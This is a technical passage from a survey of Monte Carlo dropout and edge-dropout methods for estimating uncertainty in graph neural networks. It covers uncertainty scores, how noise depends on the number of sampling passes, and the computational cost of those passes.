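Masks on features represent uncertainty about the weights, as the previous section argued, and so does node sampling, which is a special case of dropout. Masks on edges can be interpreted either as uncertainty about edge-specific weights, as Hasanzadeh and colleagues do, or as uncertainty about the graph. Huang and Chung (2020) take the second view in *Edge-variational Graph Convolutional Networks for Uncertainty-aware Disease Prediction* and call this uncertainty "orthogonal" to uncertainty about the weights. The computation and the scores are the same under both interpretations.

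DropEdge models uncertainty about a graph crudely, because it removes every edge with the same probability and never adds any. A better model of uncertainty about Cora's citations would remove doubtful ones more often and allow for missing ones. Hasanzadeh and colleagues describe an earlier method, by Zhang and others, that infers a distribution over graphs by treating the observed graph as one draw from a family of random graphs. They object that it takes a great deal of computation and that its inference ignores the node features. DropEdge takes less computation, but the spread of its predictions measures how sensitive they are to removing edges, whether or not there is reason to doubt those edges.

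Huang and Chung's Monte Carlo edge dropout runs the trained network T = 128 times, removing random edges in each pass. Each node in their graphs is a person, with measurements from medical images as features. The edges are uncertain because nobody observes the links between people, so a small network computes a link weight between 0 and 1 for each pair from other data, such as age, gender and the site that took the scan. The method averages each person's class probabilities over the passes and uses the entropy of that average as the uncertainty.

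They tested the method on 871 people from ABIDE, a collection of brain scans for autism research. The 128 passes changed the accuracy from 80.83% to 81.06% and the AUROC from 84.98% to 84.72%, both far smaller than the margins of error of about five points. A second test varied the data behind the links:

| Data used to compute the links | Accuracy | Mean uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 65.67% | 0.620 |
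| Gender | 78.53% | 0.465 |
| Gender and age | 78.07% | 0.394 |
| Site, gender and age | 81.06% | 0.307 |

With two classes the entropy can be at most 0.693, so the network with random links was close to complete uncertainty. Uncertainty fell as the links became better informed, as it should. But the entropy of an average also includes aleatoric uncertainty, so a network that had simply become more confident could have produced the same pattern in one ordinary pass. The values are also averages over all test subjects, so they do not show whether the misdiagnosed people had the highest entropy.

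Test-time augmentation runs a model on altered copies of each test input. Wang and colleagues write that nobody had explicitly used it to measure uncertainty in graph networks. Monte Carlo edge dropout arguably does this, because each pass uses an altered graph.

Training with DropEdge reduces the spread in predictions that Monte Carlo edge dropout later measures. *Aggregation Buffer* (Lee, Kong and colleagues, 2025) splits the DropEdge training loss into the ordinary loss on the full graph and a term for how much the predictions change when edges are removed. Minimising the second term pulls the predictions under different masks together. On PubMed, DropEdge lowered the second term but raised the first, and accuracy stayed about the same. The pattern was the same on all the paper's datasets.

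Lee and colleagues attribute the problem to the architecture. In a network that ignores links, the change in a layer's output is at most a constant times the change in its input. They proved that no such constant exists for a GCN when the graph changes, because a different Â can change the output even if the rows of H are identical. Some disagreement between passes with missing edges is therefore due to the GCN's architecture. To reduce it, they add a small block of parameters to a trained network and train only that block with DropEdge. This improved accuracy on several datasets, but a block that makes predictions less sensitive to missing edges should also reduce the variation between passes that an uncertainty score measures.

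### How averaging over neighbours changes the noise

The following is a calculation for a simplified layer, not an experimental result. Suppose a paper takes the plain average of one feature over d neighbours, and the feature has the value h for all of them. Dropout removes it from each neighbour independently with probability p and multiplies the surviving values by 1/(1 − p), which keeps the expected value at h. Each neighbour then contributes either 0 or h/(1 − p), with variance h²p/(1 − p). Averaging d independent contributions divides the variance by d, so the standard deviation of the average is

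h·√(p/((1 − p)d)).

At p = 0.5, the standard deviation is 0.5h for a paper with 4 neighbours and 0.1h for a paper with 100. If all papers share one mask, the neighbours lose the feature together, so the noise does not average out and the standard deviation is h for any number of neighbours.

The formula contains no labels or learned parameters. If the paper about genetic algorithms has 100 neighbours, its averaged feature is one fifth as noisy as that of a paper with 4, even if the training set has no labels from the genetic algorithms subfield. Part of the spread between passes therefore reflects how many neighbours a node has.

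The calculation extends to whole papers. Suppose each neighbour contains the same 30 words, and each word adds the same amount to a class score. At p = 0.5, the standard deviation of the score, as a share of its mean, is:

| What one zero in the mask removes | 4 neighbours | 100 neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| One word from one neighbour (dropout) | 9% | 2% |
| One word from all neighbours (dropout on whole columns) | 18% | 18% |
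| All words from one neighbour (node sampling) | 50% | 10% |

With 100 neighbours, dropping whole columns gives ten times the spread of standard dropout. The size of the spread therefore means little unless we know how the masks were shared.

Luo, Wu and Zhu (2025), in *Beyond Random Masking*, also conclude that dropout disturbs well-connected nodes less. They count a link as active for a given feature only if both papers keep that feature. For a paper with d links, they derive that the number of active links has a relative variation of √(1 − (1 − p)²)/((1 − p)√d), which at p = 0.5 is 87% for 4 links and 17% for 100. The derivation treats a paper's links as independent, although they all depend on the paper's own mask. In the layer equation above, however, only the sender's mask determines whether a feature arrives. Counting links that way gives √(p/((1 − p)d)), the same factor as in the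 simplified layer.

Real GCN layers differ from the simplified one in several ways, including their use of the weights 1/√(dᵢdⱼ) instead of a plain average. Suppose each neighbour has three links of its own, and we ignore the paper's link to itself. At p = 0.5, the standard deviation is about the same for 4 neighbours (0.45h) as for 100 (0.50h). But the weighted sum grows from 0.89h to 4.98h, so the noise still falls from 50% to 10% of the signal.

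Neighbours also have different features. If only 4 of a paper's 100 neighbours contain a word, the relative noise for that word is the same as if the paper had only 4 neighbours. In the second layer, neighbours may cite the same papers, so their noise is no longer independent. Finally, the softmax suppresses most of the noise when one class is far ahead and magnifies it when two classes are close.

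A smaller spread for well-connected papers can also be justified, because Luo and colleagues found that a GCN classified Cora papers more accurately when they had more links. The calculation shows only that the noise would shrink with the number of neighbours even if accuracy did not rise.

### Removing edges also shifts the average

This calculation does not apply to DropEdge if the layer takes a plain average over the remaining edges. If a paper and all its neighbours have the value h, the average is h whichever edges are missing, and every pass gives the same result. All the spread between passes comes from differences between neighbours, so an unfamiliar paper with very similar neighbours would get a low uncertainty score.

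DropEdge also changes the average over passes. Because a paper's link to itself always survives, its own features gain weight when other links disappear. For a plain average over a paper and its d neighbours, Singh and colleagues show that the expected weight of the paper's own features is

(1 − p^(d+1)) / ((1 − p)(d + 1)).

For a paper with 4 neighbours and p = 0.5, the expected weight on its own features is 0.39, compared with 0.20 in an ordinary pass. With DropAgg, randomly chosen papers receive nothing from their neighbours, and the weight rises to 0.60. With DropGNN, the chosen papers also send nothing, and it rises to 0.69. Node sampling with rescaling leaves the expected weight at 0.20.

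DropEdge reduces the influence of papers two steps away. If every paper has 4 neighbours, the expected weight of a path through two layers falls from 0.040 to 0.023 at p = 0.5. More passes only estimate the shifted average more precisely, so they do not remove the shift. The formulas are exact for a network without activation functions, and Singh and colleagues give approximations and upper bounds for ordinary networks.

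The shift need not make predictions worse. A network trained with DropEdge learned its weights under the same masks, so switching them off changes the conditions it was trained in. This matters for oversmoothing, in which repeated averaging makes the rows of neighbouring nodes too similar to tell apart. *Shedding Light on Random Dropping and Oversmoothing* (Xuanyuan, 2023) reports that random dropping does little against oversmoothing at test time if it is used only during training. Singh and colleagues cite the same paper as finding that averaging several random passes did better than switching the masks off.

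*DropGNN* (2021) removes whole nodes in several runs, during both training and testing, so that the network can distinguish nodes that would look identical in a single run. The dropout rate should be small, so that runs with exactly one missing neighbour are common. With ten nodes within reach and p = 0.1, 39% of runs lack exactly one node and 35% lack none. The variation between runs carries information about the shape of the neighbourhood, so it need not indicate uncertainty.

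### Learning the drop rates

Hasanzadeh and colleagues learn the rate for each layer using a beta-Bernoulli prior. They give the rate a beta distribution, which covers the numbers between 0 and 1, and draw each mask entry as a 0 or 1 with that rate. With L layers, the prior mean of the rate is 1/L, or 25% for four layers. In their definition of the masks, the rate is the probability of keeping an edge, but elsewhere in the derivation the same symbol is the probability of removing it.

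Hasanzadeh and colleagues also approximate the posterior over each rate. They use the Kumaraswamy distribution, which resembles the beta distribution but is easier to sample from, and training adjusts its two parameters. As in Concrete Dropout, ordinary gradients cannot adjust the rate through masks of exact zeros and ones, so they tried two solutions.

One is the continuous relaxation from Concrete Dropout. Its gradient is easy to compute but slightly wrong, because the masks are no longer exact.

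The other is the Augment-REINFORCE-Merge (ARM) estimator, which keeps exact masks and gives the correct gradient on average. It draws a uniform random number u for each edge and uses it to build two masks. If the probability of keeping an edge is 0.7, one mask keeps the edge when u is above 0.3 and the other keeps it when u is below 0.7, so each keeps it 70% of the time. For each gradient, ARM runs the network twice, once with each mask, subtracts the second loss from the first, and multiplies the difference by u − 0.5. Suppose u is 0.9, so only the first mask keeps the edge. If the loss was higher with that mask, the result for this edge is positive, which lowers the probability of keeping edges.

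Graph DropConnect also needs many random numbers. With the 128 hidden units Hasanzadeh and colleagues used, separate masks for every pair of features would take about 2.4 billion random numbers in the first layer for Cora. They instead drew one mask of about 13,000 numbers for each block of features, with one block in the first layer and two in each later layer. With a single block, all features lose the same edges, so the first layer was in effect DropEdge with a learned rate. The experiments therefore used only a small part of the flexibility the equation allows.

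### Effects on accuracy

In 2020, Graph DropConnect with learned rates clearly beat the alternatives on four-layer networks. Hasanzadeh and colleagues report these accuracies on Cora, averaged over five runs:

| Method | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Dropout | 80.98% | 78.24% |
| DropEdge | 78.36% | 73.40% |
| Dropout and DropEdge | 80.58% | 79.20% |
| DropEdge with learned rates | 81.58% | 80.42% |
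| Graph DropConnect with learned rates | 81.80% | 82.20% |

These results use the continuous relaxation; with ARM, the four-layer network reached 82.40%. Much of the gain came from learning the rates, which improved four-layer DropEdge by 7 points. Separate masks for blocks of features added less than 2 points. With two layers, the usual depth for Cora, Graph DropConnect was less than 1 point better than dropout.

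Better-tuned networks have since exceeded these figures. Luo and colleagues used the same Cora split and added batch normalisation, which rescales each feature during training. Their GCN reached 83.18% without dropout and 85.22% with dropout. It reached 84.88% with DropEdge, 84.92% when whole nodes were removed and 84.78% with DropMessage. The four schemes differ by less than the variation of about 0.6 points between runs, so accuracy on Cora gives little reason to prefer one. The comparison did not include Graph DropConnect.

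Masks can hurt accuracy more on graphs with little homophily. Singh and colleagues trained networks with 2 to 8 layers and dropout rates from 0 to 0.9, then tested them with the masks off. For GCNs with DropEdge, the rank correlation between dropout rate and test accuracy was +0.40 on Cora and −0.72 on Chameleon, the Wikipedia network. For standard dropout, it was +0.03 on Cora and −0.61 on Chameleon. Training accuracy on graphs like Chameleon rose with the DropEdge rate, and Singh and colleagues suggest that the networks overfitted to information from nearby nodes. Training with a higher rate to get more spread between passes may therefore reduce accuracy on such graphs.

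Singh (2025), in *Effects of Dropout on Performance in Long-Range Graph Learning Tasks*, proposes DropSens, a modified method designed to reduce this harm. GCNs with DropSens consistently outperformed methods that rewire the graph to help information travel further.

### Testing the uncertainty of Graph DropConnect

Hasanzadeh and colleagues judged their uncertainty estimates with a measure called Patch Accuracy vs Patch Uncertainty (PAvPU). It counts a prediction as certain if its uncertainty is below a chosen threshold and then computes

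PAvPU = (accurate and certain + inaccurate and uncertain) / all predictions.

Suppose a network classifies 80 of 100 papers correctly. If it is certain about 70 of the correct ones and uncertain about 12 of the wrong ones, its PAvPU is 82%.

Hasanzadeh and colleagues compared a four-layer GCN using Graph DropConnect with one using standard dropout. They ran 20 passes through each and measured uncertainty by predictive entropy. Graph DropConnect had the higher PAvPU at every threshold from half the maximum uncertainty to the maximum. They show results for one random initialisation and write that others gave the same trend.

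Comparing networks by PAvPU favours the more accurate one. If the threshold is so high that every prediction counts as certain, PAvPU equals accuracy, and Graph DropConnect was about 4 points more accurate than dropout on four-layer Cora networks. Its higher PAvPU therefore does not show that its uncertainty scores were better at identifying wrong predictions.

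## From sampled predictions to a score, and how many passes it takes

The rest of the procedure is the same whatever the masks remove. The user chooses which formula turns a node's sampled predictions into an uncertainty score and how many passes to run.

### Running the passes

For Kipf and Welling's two-layer network on Cora, Monte Carlo dropout consists of these steps:

1. Train the network with dropout as usual, and leave its weights alone from then on.
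2. Set the network to test mode, then switch only the dropout back on, at the rate p used in training.
3. Draw new masks: 2,708 × 1,433 zeros and ones for the word features and 2,708 × 16 for the hidden units.
4. Run the network over the whole graph and store the seven class probabilities of every node.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until every node has T sets of probabilities.
6. Average the T sets. The class with the highest average is the node's prediction.
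7. Compute an uncertainty score for each node from its T sets, and rank the nodes by it.

Each pass covers the whole graph and yields one sample for every node, so T passes are enough for all 2,708 papers. With T = 100, the samples amount to 1.9 million numbers. On a much larger graph, the user can replace the stored samples with running sums of each node's probabilities, squared probabilities and single-pass entropies. All the scores below can be computed from these sums.

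The dropout rate at test time should match the training rate, because the weights were fitted under that rate and a different one would produce a distribution q that training has not optimised. *A General Framework for quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic uncertainty* (2022) keeps the training rate when it measures a graph network's epistemic uncertainty by the variance over dropout passes. The rate also affects the size of the scores. In *Towards Trustworthy AI for Glioma Diagnosis*, Mosquera Rojas, van der Voort and colleagues (2026) varied the rate from 0.2 to 0.6 in a network that analyses brain scans, and the uncertainty scores generally rose with it.

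The average in step 6 must be over probabilities, not over the scores that enter the softmax. If two passes of a two-class model give one class probabilities of 99% and 50%, the average is 74.5%, but averaging the scores first gives 91%. Modern libraries multiply the surviving values by 1/(1 − p) whenever dropout is on, so the passes need no further scaling. Srivastava and colleagues' method shrinks the weights at test time instead of applying masks, and doing both at p = 0.5 would make the signals too small.

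Step 2 begins with test mode because layers other than dropout can also work differently in training. Batch normalisation, which Luo and colleagues added to their GCN, shifts and rescales each feature using its mean and spread. In test mode it takes these from averages stored during training, but in training mode it computes them from the nodes in the current pass.

Switching the whole network to training mode is the easiest way to turn dropout on, but with batch normalisation it has two side effects. First, a node's probabilities depend on which other nodes are in the pass. If most of them are papers on genetic algorithms, normalising by their own mean removes part of what distinguishes them from other papers. Second, each pass partly overwrites the stored averages. PyTorch replaces 10% each time by default, so after 100 passes almost nothing from training remains, and later passes in evaluation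 mode also give different predictions. These effects are probably small if the network was trained on the same full graph, and larger in inductive work.

Parekh and Bekemeyer (2026), in *Goal-Driven Adaptive Sampling Strategies for Machine Learning Models Predicting Fields*, use a graph neural network to predict the pressure on an aircraft's surface and run it in training mode to obtain dropout samples. This is safe only if no layer other than dropout behaves differently in training mode. Much GCN code ties dropout to the mode of the whole network, so the user may have to add a separate switch for dropout.

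### Five scores from the same samples

Let pₜ(c) be the probability of class c in pass t, p̄(c) its average over the T passes, and C the number of classes. The entropy of a set of probabilities is H(p) = −Σ_c p(c) log p(c). It is zero if one class has all the probability and reaches its maximum, log C, if all classes are equally likely. The usual scores are:

| Score | Formula |
|---|---|
| Predictive entropy | H(p̄) |
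| Expected entropy | (1/T) Σₜ H(pₜ) |
| Mutual information | H(p̄) − (1/T) Σₜ H(pₜ) |
| Variance | (1/C) Σ_c (1/T) Σₜ (pₜ(c) − p̄(c))² |
| One minus the highest mean probability | 1 − max_c p̄(c) |

Predictive entropy is used to measure total uncertainty, expected entropy the aleatoric part, and mutual information the epistemic part. Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues explain the name mutual information in *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026). Suppose someone picks one of the T passes at random and draws a class from its probabilities. Mutual information measures how much one can learn from the class about which pass was picked. If all passes give the same probabilities, one learns nothing.

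Three nodes with two possible classes show how the scores differ. Node A gets the probabilities (0.9, 0.1) in every pass, and node B gets (0.5, 0.5) in every pass. Node C alternates between (0.95, 0.05) and (0.05, 0.95). With natural logarithms, the scores are:

| Score | Node A | Node B | Node C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive entropy | 0.325 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| Expected entropy | 0.325 | 0.693 | 0.199 |
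| Mutual information | 0 | 0 | 0.495 |
| Variance | 0 | 0 | 0.203 |
| One minus the highest mean probability | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Nodes B and C have the same average, (0.5, 0.5), so no score that uses only the average can separate them. Mutual information and variance separate them because they measure disagreement between passes. Expected entropy also differs between them, but it ranks C as the least uncertain of the three nodes because each pass is confident.

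B behaves like the Cora paper that combines two known subfields, and C behaves as the Cora paper on genetic algorithms should. A librarian looking for likely errors needs both papers near the top of the list, and predictive entropy puts them there. Someone choosing papers to label for more training would want C but not B.

Studies do not always make this distinction. *Uncertainty-Matching Graph Neural Networks to Defend Against Poisoning Attacks* (2020) averages T dropout passes for each node and uses the entropy of the average as an estimate of "model uncertainty". Under this score, node B has the maximum possible model uncertainty even though its passes never disagree. Huang and Chung's edge-dropout score is the same quantity.

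### Variance and mutual information

Many studies use variance instead of mutual information. *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection* (2018) calls this somewhat ad hoc but argues that it tends to work because variance is the leading term in a series expansion of mutual information.

Expanding the entropy around the mean probabilities gives a more precise relation for small spreads:

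mutual information ≈ ½ Σ_c Var(c)/p̄(c),

where Var(c) is the variance of class c's probability over the passes. Dividing by p̄(c) gives more weight to changes in unlikely classes. Suppose two nodes have the same standard deviation of 0.05, but the mean probability of the leading class is 50% for one and 90% for the other. Their variances are equal, while the mutual information is about 0.005 for the first node and 0.014 for the second. The two scores can therefore rank the same nodes differently.

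Hoblos, Dridi and colleagues (2026), in *Dirichlet-Based Monte Carlo Dropout for Uncertainty Estimation in Neural Networks*, combine the mean m and variance v of the predicted class's probability in another way. They compute

S = m(1 − m)/v − 1

and use u = C/|S| as the uncertainty. S is the strength parameter of a Dirichlet distribution, which is a probability distribution over sets of class probabilities. The larger S is, the more closely the distribution concentrates around its mean. When the passes agree, v is small, S is large and u is close to zero. In a test on images of handwritten digits, u was 0.33 for ordinary test digits and 19.19 for pictures of clothing.

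This score is unstable when there are few passes and their predictions disagree strongly. Hoblos and colleagues compute v by dividing by T − 1 instead of T. For node C, with the passes split equally between the two predictions, u is then 27 at T = 4, 69 at T = 6, 18 at T = 10 and 9 at T = 100. At T = 4, S is negative, and the score is positive only because it uses the absolute value. Their experiments used 100 passes, where the effect is small.

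### Errors from running too few passes

Each pass draws its dropout masks independently, so the T probabilities predicted for a class are independent draws from one distribution. If this distribution has standard deviation s, the average of the T probabilities has standard error s/√T.

Suppose each pass gives node C one of its two predictions with equal probability. Then s = 0.45, and the standard error of its mean probability is 0.14 at T = 10 and 0.045 at T = 100. The true mean is 50%, but with 10 passes the average gives one class 68% or more about a third of the time. With 100 passes, this happens less than once in ten thousand runs.

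Halving the standard error takes four times as many passes. A probability cannot have a standard deviation above 0.5, so 2,500 passes always reduce the standard error to 0.01 or less. Most nodes need far fewer passes to reach 0.01. For example, 25 are enough when s = 0.05.

Mutual information also has a bias. The average of T samples lies closer to those samples than the true mean does, so the variance around it is too small, by a factor of 1 − 1/T on average. For small spreads, mutual information is proportional to these variances, which gives

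average estimate ≈ (1 − 1/T) × limit,

where the limit is the value after infinitely many passes. With two passes the estimate is on average half of the limit, and with ten it is 90%. The rule works fairly well even for node C, whose spread is large. It predicts an average estimate of 0.445 at T = 10, the exact figure is 0.452, and the limit is 0.495.

The factor is about the same for every node, so it does not change the ranking by mutual information. But if the user sets a threshold with 100 passes and then applies it with 10, fewer nodes will exceed it.

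The bias comes entirely from the predictive entropy, because the expected entropy is a plain average and therefore unbiased. This bias can slightly change how nodes rank by predictive entropy. With 10 passes, node C's predictive entropy averages 0.651 and node B's is always 0.693, although the two would be equal with infinitely many passes.

Christensen and colleagues reduce the bias of mutual information with the jackknife, a standard statistical correction. It recomputes the score T times, leaving out a different pass each time. If I_T is the score from all passes and I_{T−1} is the average of the recomputed scores, the corrected value is T·I_T − (T − 1)·I_{T−1}. Under the rule above, the factor cancels and only the limit remains. The correction makes scores from different numbers of passes comparable but does not remove their random noise.

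That noise can be considerable. Pim and Pryer (2026), in *Multi-level Monte Carlo Dropout for Efficient Uncertainty Quantification*, give the sampling variance of an estimated variance as

(μ₄ − v²(T − 3)/(T − 1))/T,

where v is the true variance over masks and μ₄ is the average fourth power of the distance from the mean. If the samples follow a normal distribution, μ₄ = 3v², and the formula reduces to a relative standard error of √(2/(T − 1)). The errors for different T are then:

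| T | Standard error of node C's mean | Mutual information, average share of its limit | Relative error of a node's variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.14 | 90% | 47% |
| 20 | 0.10 | 95% | 32% |
| 30 | 0.08 | 97% | 26% |
| 100 | 0.045 | 99% | 14% |
| 200 | 0.032 | 99.5% | 10% |
| 10,000 | 0.0045 | 99.99% | 1.4% |

The bias almost disappears after a few dozen passes, while the noise in a single node's score falls much more slowly. The last column assumes a normal distribution, and the error is larger when a node's prediction changes under only a few masks. Suppose 2% of masks flip a node from one class to the other. With 10 passes, there is an 82% chance that none of them flips the node, which then appears completely certain. With 100 passes, that chance is 13%.

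### Limits on the scores of confident nodes

The number of passes also limits the values the scores can take. Mutual information cannot exceed the logarithm of the number of classes C or the number of passes T, whichever is smaller. Cora has seven classes, so mutual information can cover its full range only with seven or more passes.

Christensen and colleagues found a less obvious restriction, which is that using few passes limits how much mutual information a node with low uncertainty can have. Suppose a node's predictive entropy is 0.056, which corresponds to mean probabilities of 99% and 1%. With 100 passes, this can happen if 99 passes give the first class 100% and one gives the second class 100%. Every pass is then certain, so the expected entropy is zero and the mutual information is the full 0.056. Ten passes cannot produce this pattern. The closest they come is nine passes that give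 the first class 100% and one that gives it 90%, for a mutual information of 0.023 and an expected entropy of 0.033.

With few passes, confident nodes get more aleatoric than epistemic uncertainty whichever dropout masks are drawn. Christensen and colleagues proved for two classes that this effect is confined to nodes with an expected entropy of at most log(2)/T, where T is the number of passes, and simulations support the same result for more classes. The limit is 0.069 for 10 passes and 0.007 for 100. The effect should matter less for an ordinary GCN on Cora, which tends to be under-confident, than for networks that predict most nodes' classes with probabilities near 100%.

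### When noise changes the ranking

When nodes are ranked by score, an error in a score matters only if it changes their order. Suppose the true variance of one node is 1.5 times that of another, and the samples are independent and normally distributed. The estimated variances put the two nodes in the wrong order about 28% of the time with 10 passes, and about 2% of the time with 100.

The effect on the AUROC depends on how much the nodes' true variances differ. To calculate it, suppose the logarithm of the true variance is normally distributed within both the correctly classified and the misclassified nodes, with the same standard deviation in each group. Suppose also that the two means are far enough apart that infinitely many passes would give an AUROC of 80%. With a standard deviation of 1, about two thirds of the nodes in each group have a variance within a factor of 2.7 of the group's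 typical variance. With a standard deviation of 0.3, that factor is 1.35.

| T | AUROC if variances differ widely (1) | AUROC if they are similar (0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 70% | 58% |
| 5 | 74% | 62% |
| 10 | 77% | 67% |
| 30 | 79% | 74% |
| 100 | 80% | 78% |

If the variances differ widely between nodes, 10 passes lose about 3 points and 30 lose less than 1. If the variances are similar, even 30 passes lose about 6 points, because the noise is larger than most of the differences.

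The first case is probably closer for standard dropout on a citation graph. In the previous section's simplified layer, the difference in neighbour count alone made the variance 25 times as large for a paper with 4 neighbours as for one with 100. Masking whole feature columns does not create this difference in variance, so it may take more passes to produce an equally stable ranking.

The scores of papers that share a neighbour are also not independent, because each pass removes the same words from that neighbour for all of them. This doesn't change the standard error of each node's score, but the scores in a neighbourhood can all be too high or too low at the same time. The AUROC may therefore differ more between two runs of the complete procedure than it would if the nodes were independent.

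### The numbers of passes in published work

Published studies have used from 10 to 10,000 passes. At the low end, *Uncertainty-Calibrated Diffusion for Reliable 3D Molecular Graph Generation* (Wan, Qu and Liu, 2026) uses dropout to improve a network that generates molecules. *Uncertainty-Aware Online Extrinsic Calibration* (2025) uses it to estimate the relative position and rotation of sensors. *probly* (2026), a software library for uncertainty methods, includes Monte Carlo dropout in its benchmark. *Calibrated and uncertain?* (Grefsrud, Buanes and Blaser, 2025) compares six methods on artificial two-class data.

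| Study | Task | T | Measured effect of changing T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wan and colleagues | Generating molecules | 10 | Little gain above 10 |
| Hasanzadeh and colleagues | Classifying papers in a citation graph | 20 | – |
| *Uncertainty-Aware Online Extrinsic Calibration* | Aligning sensors | 25 | Most of the gain between 5 and 25 |
| Mosquera Rojas and colleagues | Diagnosing brain tumours | 30 | Average scores level off at 20 to 30 |
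| Hoblos and colleagues | Classifying digits and passenger records | 100 | – |
| *probly* | Benchmark of uncertainty methods | 100 | – |
| Huang and Chung | Diagnosing autism in a graph of people | 128 | – |
| Grefsrud and colleagues | Classifying artificial points | 200 | No significant change at 50 or 500 |
| Parekh and Bekemeyer | Predicting pressure on an aircraft | 10,000 | – |

Parekh and Bekemeyer do not explain why they used 10,000 passes when they describe their procedure. The studies that varied the number of passes suggest that far fewer are enough, but they measured different things, and none measured how well a score ranks nodes.

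Mosquera Rojas and colleagues varied T from 10 to 100 in steps of 10 and chose 30 because the predictive, aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, averaged over their test cases, had generally levelled off by then. For mutual information, the bias formula predicts such a plateau for any dataset, with the average reaching 95% of its limit at 20 passes and 97% at 30. The plateau is therefore weak evidence that the scores of individual patients have settled. If a patient's sampled predictions are roughly normal, their variance still has an error of about 26% at T = 30.

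Grefsrud and colleagues used the mean and standard deviation of 200 passes and found that using 50 or 500 instead made no significant difference to their results. This finding calls for similar caution because many of those results are averages over thousands of test points, in which the noise at individual points largely cancels out.

Wan and colleagues come closest to a test on graphs. Their generator starts from random noise and removes it step by step until a molecule remains, and one of the networks they tested for this is a graph neural network. At each step, they run the network several times with dropout and use the spread to reduce the random noise that the generator adds. The number of passes affected the quality of the molecules as follows:

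| Passes per step | Stable molecules | Chemically valid molecules |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 82.0% | 91.9% |
| 3 | 86.7% | 93.8% |
| 5 | 87.0% | 94.0% |
| 10 | 87.2% | 94.3% |
| 20 | 87.3% | 94.6% |
| 30 | 87.4% | 94.6% |

Three passes gave most of the improvement. Going from 10 to 30 passes added 0.2 points of stability, no more than the standard deviation between repeated runs. But the theory uses one variance for all the coordinates of a molecule at a given step, so errors in the estimates for different atoms can average out, whereas ranking nodes requires a reliable estimate for each one.

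The sensor study used the interval score, which penalises intervals both for being wide and for missing the true value. The score improved mainly between 5 and 25 passes and more slowly after that. The number of passes mattered more than the dropout rate.

Christensen and colleagues tested how the number of samples affects the detection of unfamiliar inputs, a task closer to the one on Cora. They withheld three classes of images from training and tried to detect them by the uncertainty of the predictions. Detection improved with more samples, whether they measured uncertainty by expected entropy or mutual information. However, each sample came from a separately trained network, and the inputs were images.

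No one appears to have published a test of how T affects the detection of misclassified or out-of-distribution nodes. A user can measure this on a particular graph by storing 200 passes for the validation nodes and drawing random subsets of 10, 30 and 100 passes. Comparing AUROC across subset sizes shows how much detection improves with T, and the variation between subsets of the same size shows how much the result depends on chance. Pim and Pryer describe a stricter version that repeats the whole estimate with new masks each time, but this multiplies the number of passes by the number of repetitions.

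### What more passes leave unchanged

Pim and Pryer point out that the number of passes, T, controls the sampling error and the amount of computation but not the model's bias, so the error from using q in place of the posterior remains however large T is.

For example, Grefsrud and colleagues trained networks on points in a plane, most of them within about 30 units of the centre, and tested them on points 80 to 120 and 700 to 1,000 units away. A Gaussian process gave the distant points probabilities of about 50% and high uncertainty. The network with dropout gave one class a probability near 100%, with almost no spread between passes. Running 500 passes instead of 200 would only measure that small spread more precisely.

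Parekh and Bekemeyer used 10,000 passes, which left almost no sampling error. If their samples were roughly normal, that many passes would determine a variance to within about 1.4%. They still report that the dropout estimates were sometimes erratic as they added new training simulations. Something other than sampling error must have caused this, perhaps the retraining after each new simulation, which changed both the predictions and their variance.

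## What the passes cost in time, and how to lower it

T passes take about T times as long as one, unless they share some of the work. Whether this matters depends on how long one pass takes and how often the user needs new scores.

### The two parts of a pass

A GCN layer, H′ = σ(ÂHW), does two kinds of work. Multiplying by W turns the F numbers in each node's row into F′ new ones, which takes F × F′ multiplications per node. Multiplying by Â then adds up the new rows over the links. Suppose the graph has N nodes, and Â has E nonzero entries, one for each direction of every link and one for each node's link to itself. T passes then take

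T · Σ (N·F·F′ + E·F′)

multiplications, where the sum runs over the layers. Masks add a little to this, because each pass also has to draw new random numbers and apply them.

The formula assumes that each layer multiplies by W before summing over the links. Summing first gives the same result but takes E·F multiplications instead of E·F′. In the first layer for a citation graph, F is the number of words and F′ is the much smaller number of hidden units.

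Stadler and colleagues timed several methods on eight graphs. The smallest was CoraML, a version of Cora with 2,995 papers and 2,879 word features. The largest was OGBN-Arxiv, a citation graph with 169,343 papers and 128 features per paper. Their GCN had two layers and 64 hidden units for CoraML, and three layers with 256 hidden units for OGBN-Arxiv. For one pass, the formula gives these numbers of multiplications:

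| | CoraML | OGBN-Arxiv |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplying by the weights | 553 million | 18.4 billion |
| Adding up over the links | 1.4 million | 1.4 billion |

The counts include multiplications by zero. A CoraML paper contains on average only about 50 of the 2,879 words, so code that skips the zeros needs about 12 million multiplications in total instead of 555 million.

Summing over links probably accounts for a larger share of a pass's running time than of its multiplications. The computer has to fetch rows from scattered places in memory for these sums, whereas it can work through the weight multiplications in order. Amazon Computers, a network of products that customers buy together, has 5.5 times as many links as the citation graph PubMed. A pass over Amazon Computers took 2.4 times as long as one over PubMed, although it needs only 12% more multiplications if the code does not skip zeros.

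### Ten passes on real graphs

Stadler and colleagues used a single GTX 1080 Ti, a graphics card from 2017. They ran ten dropout passes and mention, without figures, that more passes brought no visible improvement. Their ensemble had ten GCNs trained from different random starting weights. The other methods in the table need only one pass: an energy score computed from an ordinary GCN's outputs, the Graph Posterior Network, and GKDE-GCN, which uses each node's distance to the labelled nodes.

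| Method | CoraML, scoring | OGBN-Arxiv, scoring | CoraML, training | OGBN-Arxiv, training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary pass | 2.55 ms | 60.90 ms | 47 s | 329 s |
| Monte Carlo dropout, 10 passes | 24.40 ms | 637.63 ms | 47 s | 329 s |
| Ensemble of 10 networks | 23.18 ms | 548.27 ms | 473 s | 3,294 s |
| Energy score | 2.78 ms | 62.45 ms | 47 s | 329 s |
| Graph Posterior Network | 9.35 ms | 275.69 ms | 10 s | 2,393 s |
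| GKDE-GCN | 2.61 ms | 62.21 ms | 46 s | 60,185 s |

Across the eight graphs, ten dropout passes took 9.1 to 11.3 times as long as one ordinary pass, so the passes evidently shared no work. Dropout was 5% to 17% slower than the ensemble of ten networks, which also needs ten passes but doesn't draw dropout masks.

On OGBN-Arxiv, dropout took 3.8 microseconds per paper. At the same speed, 100 passes over the whole graph would take 6.4 seconds.

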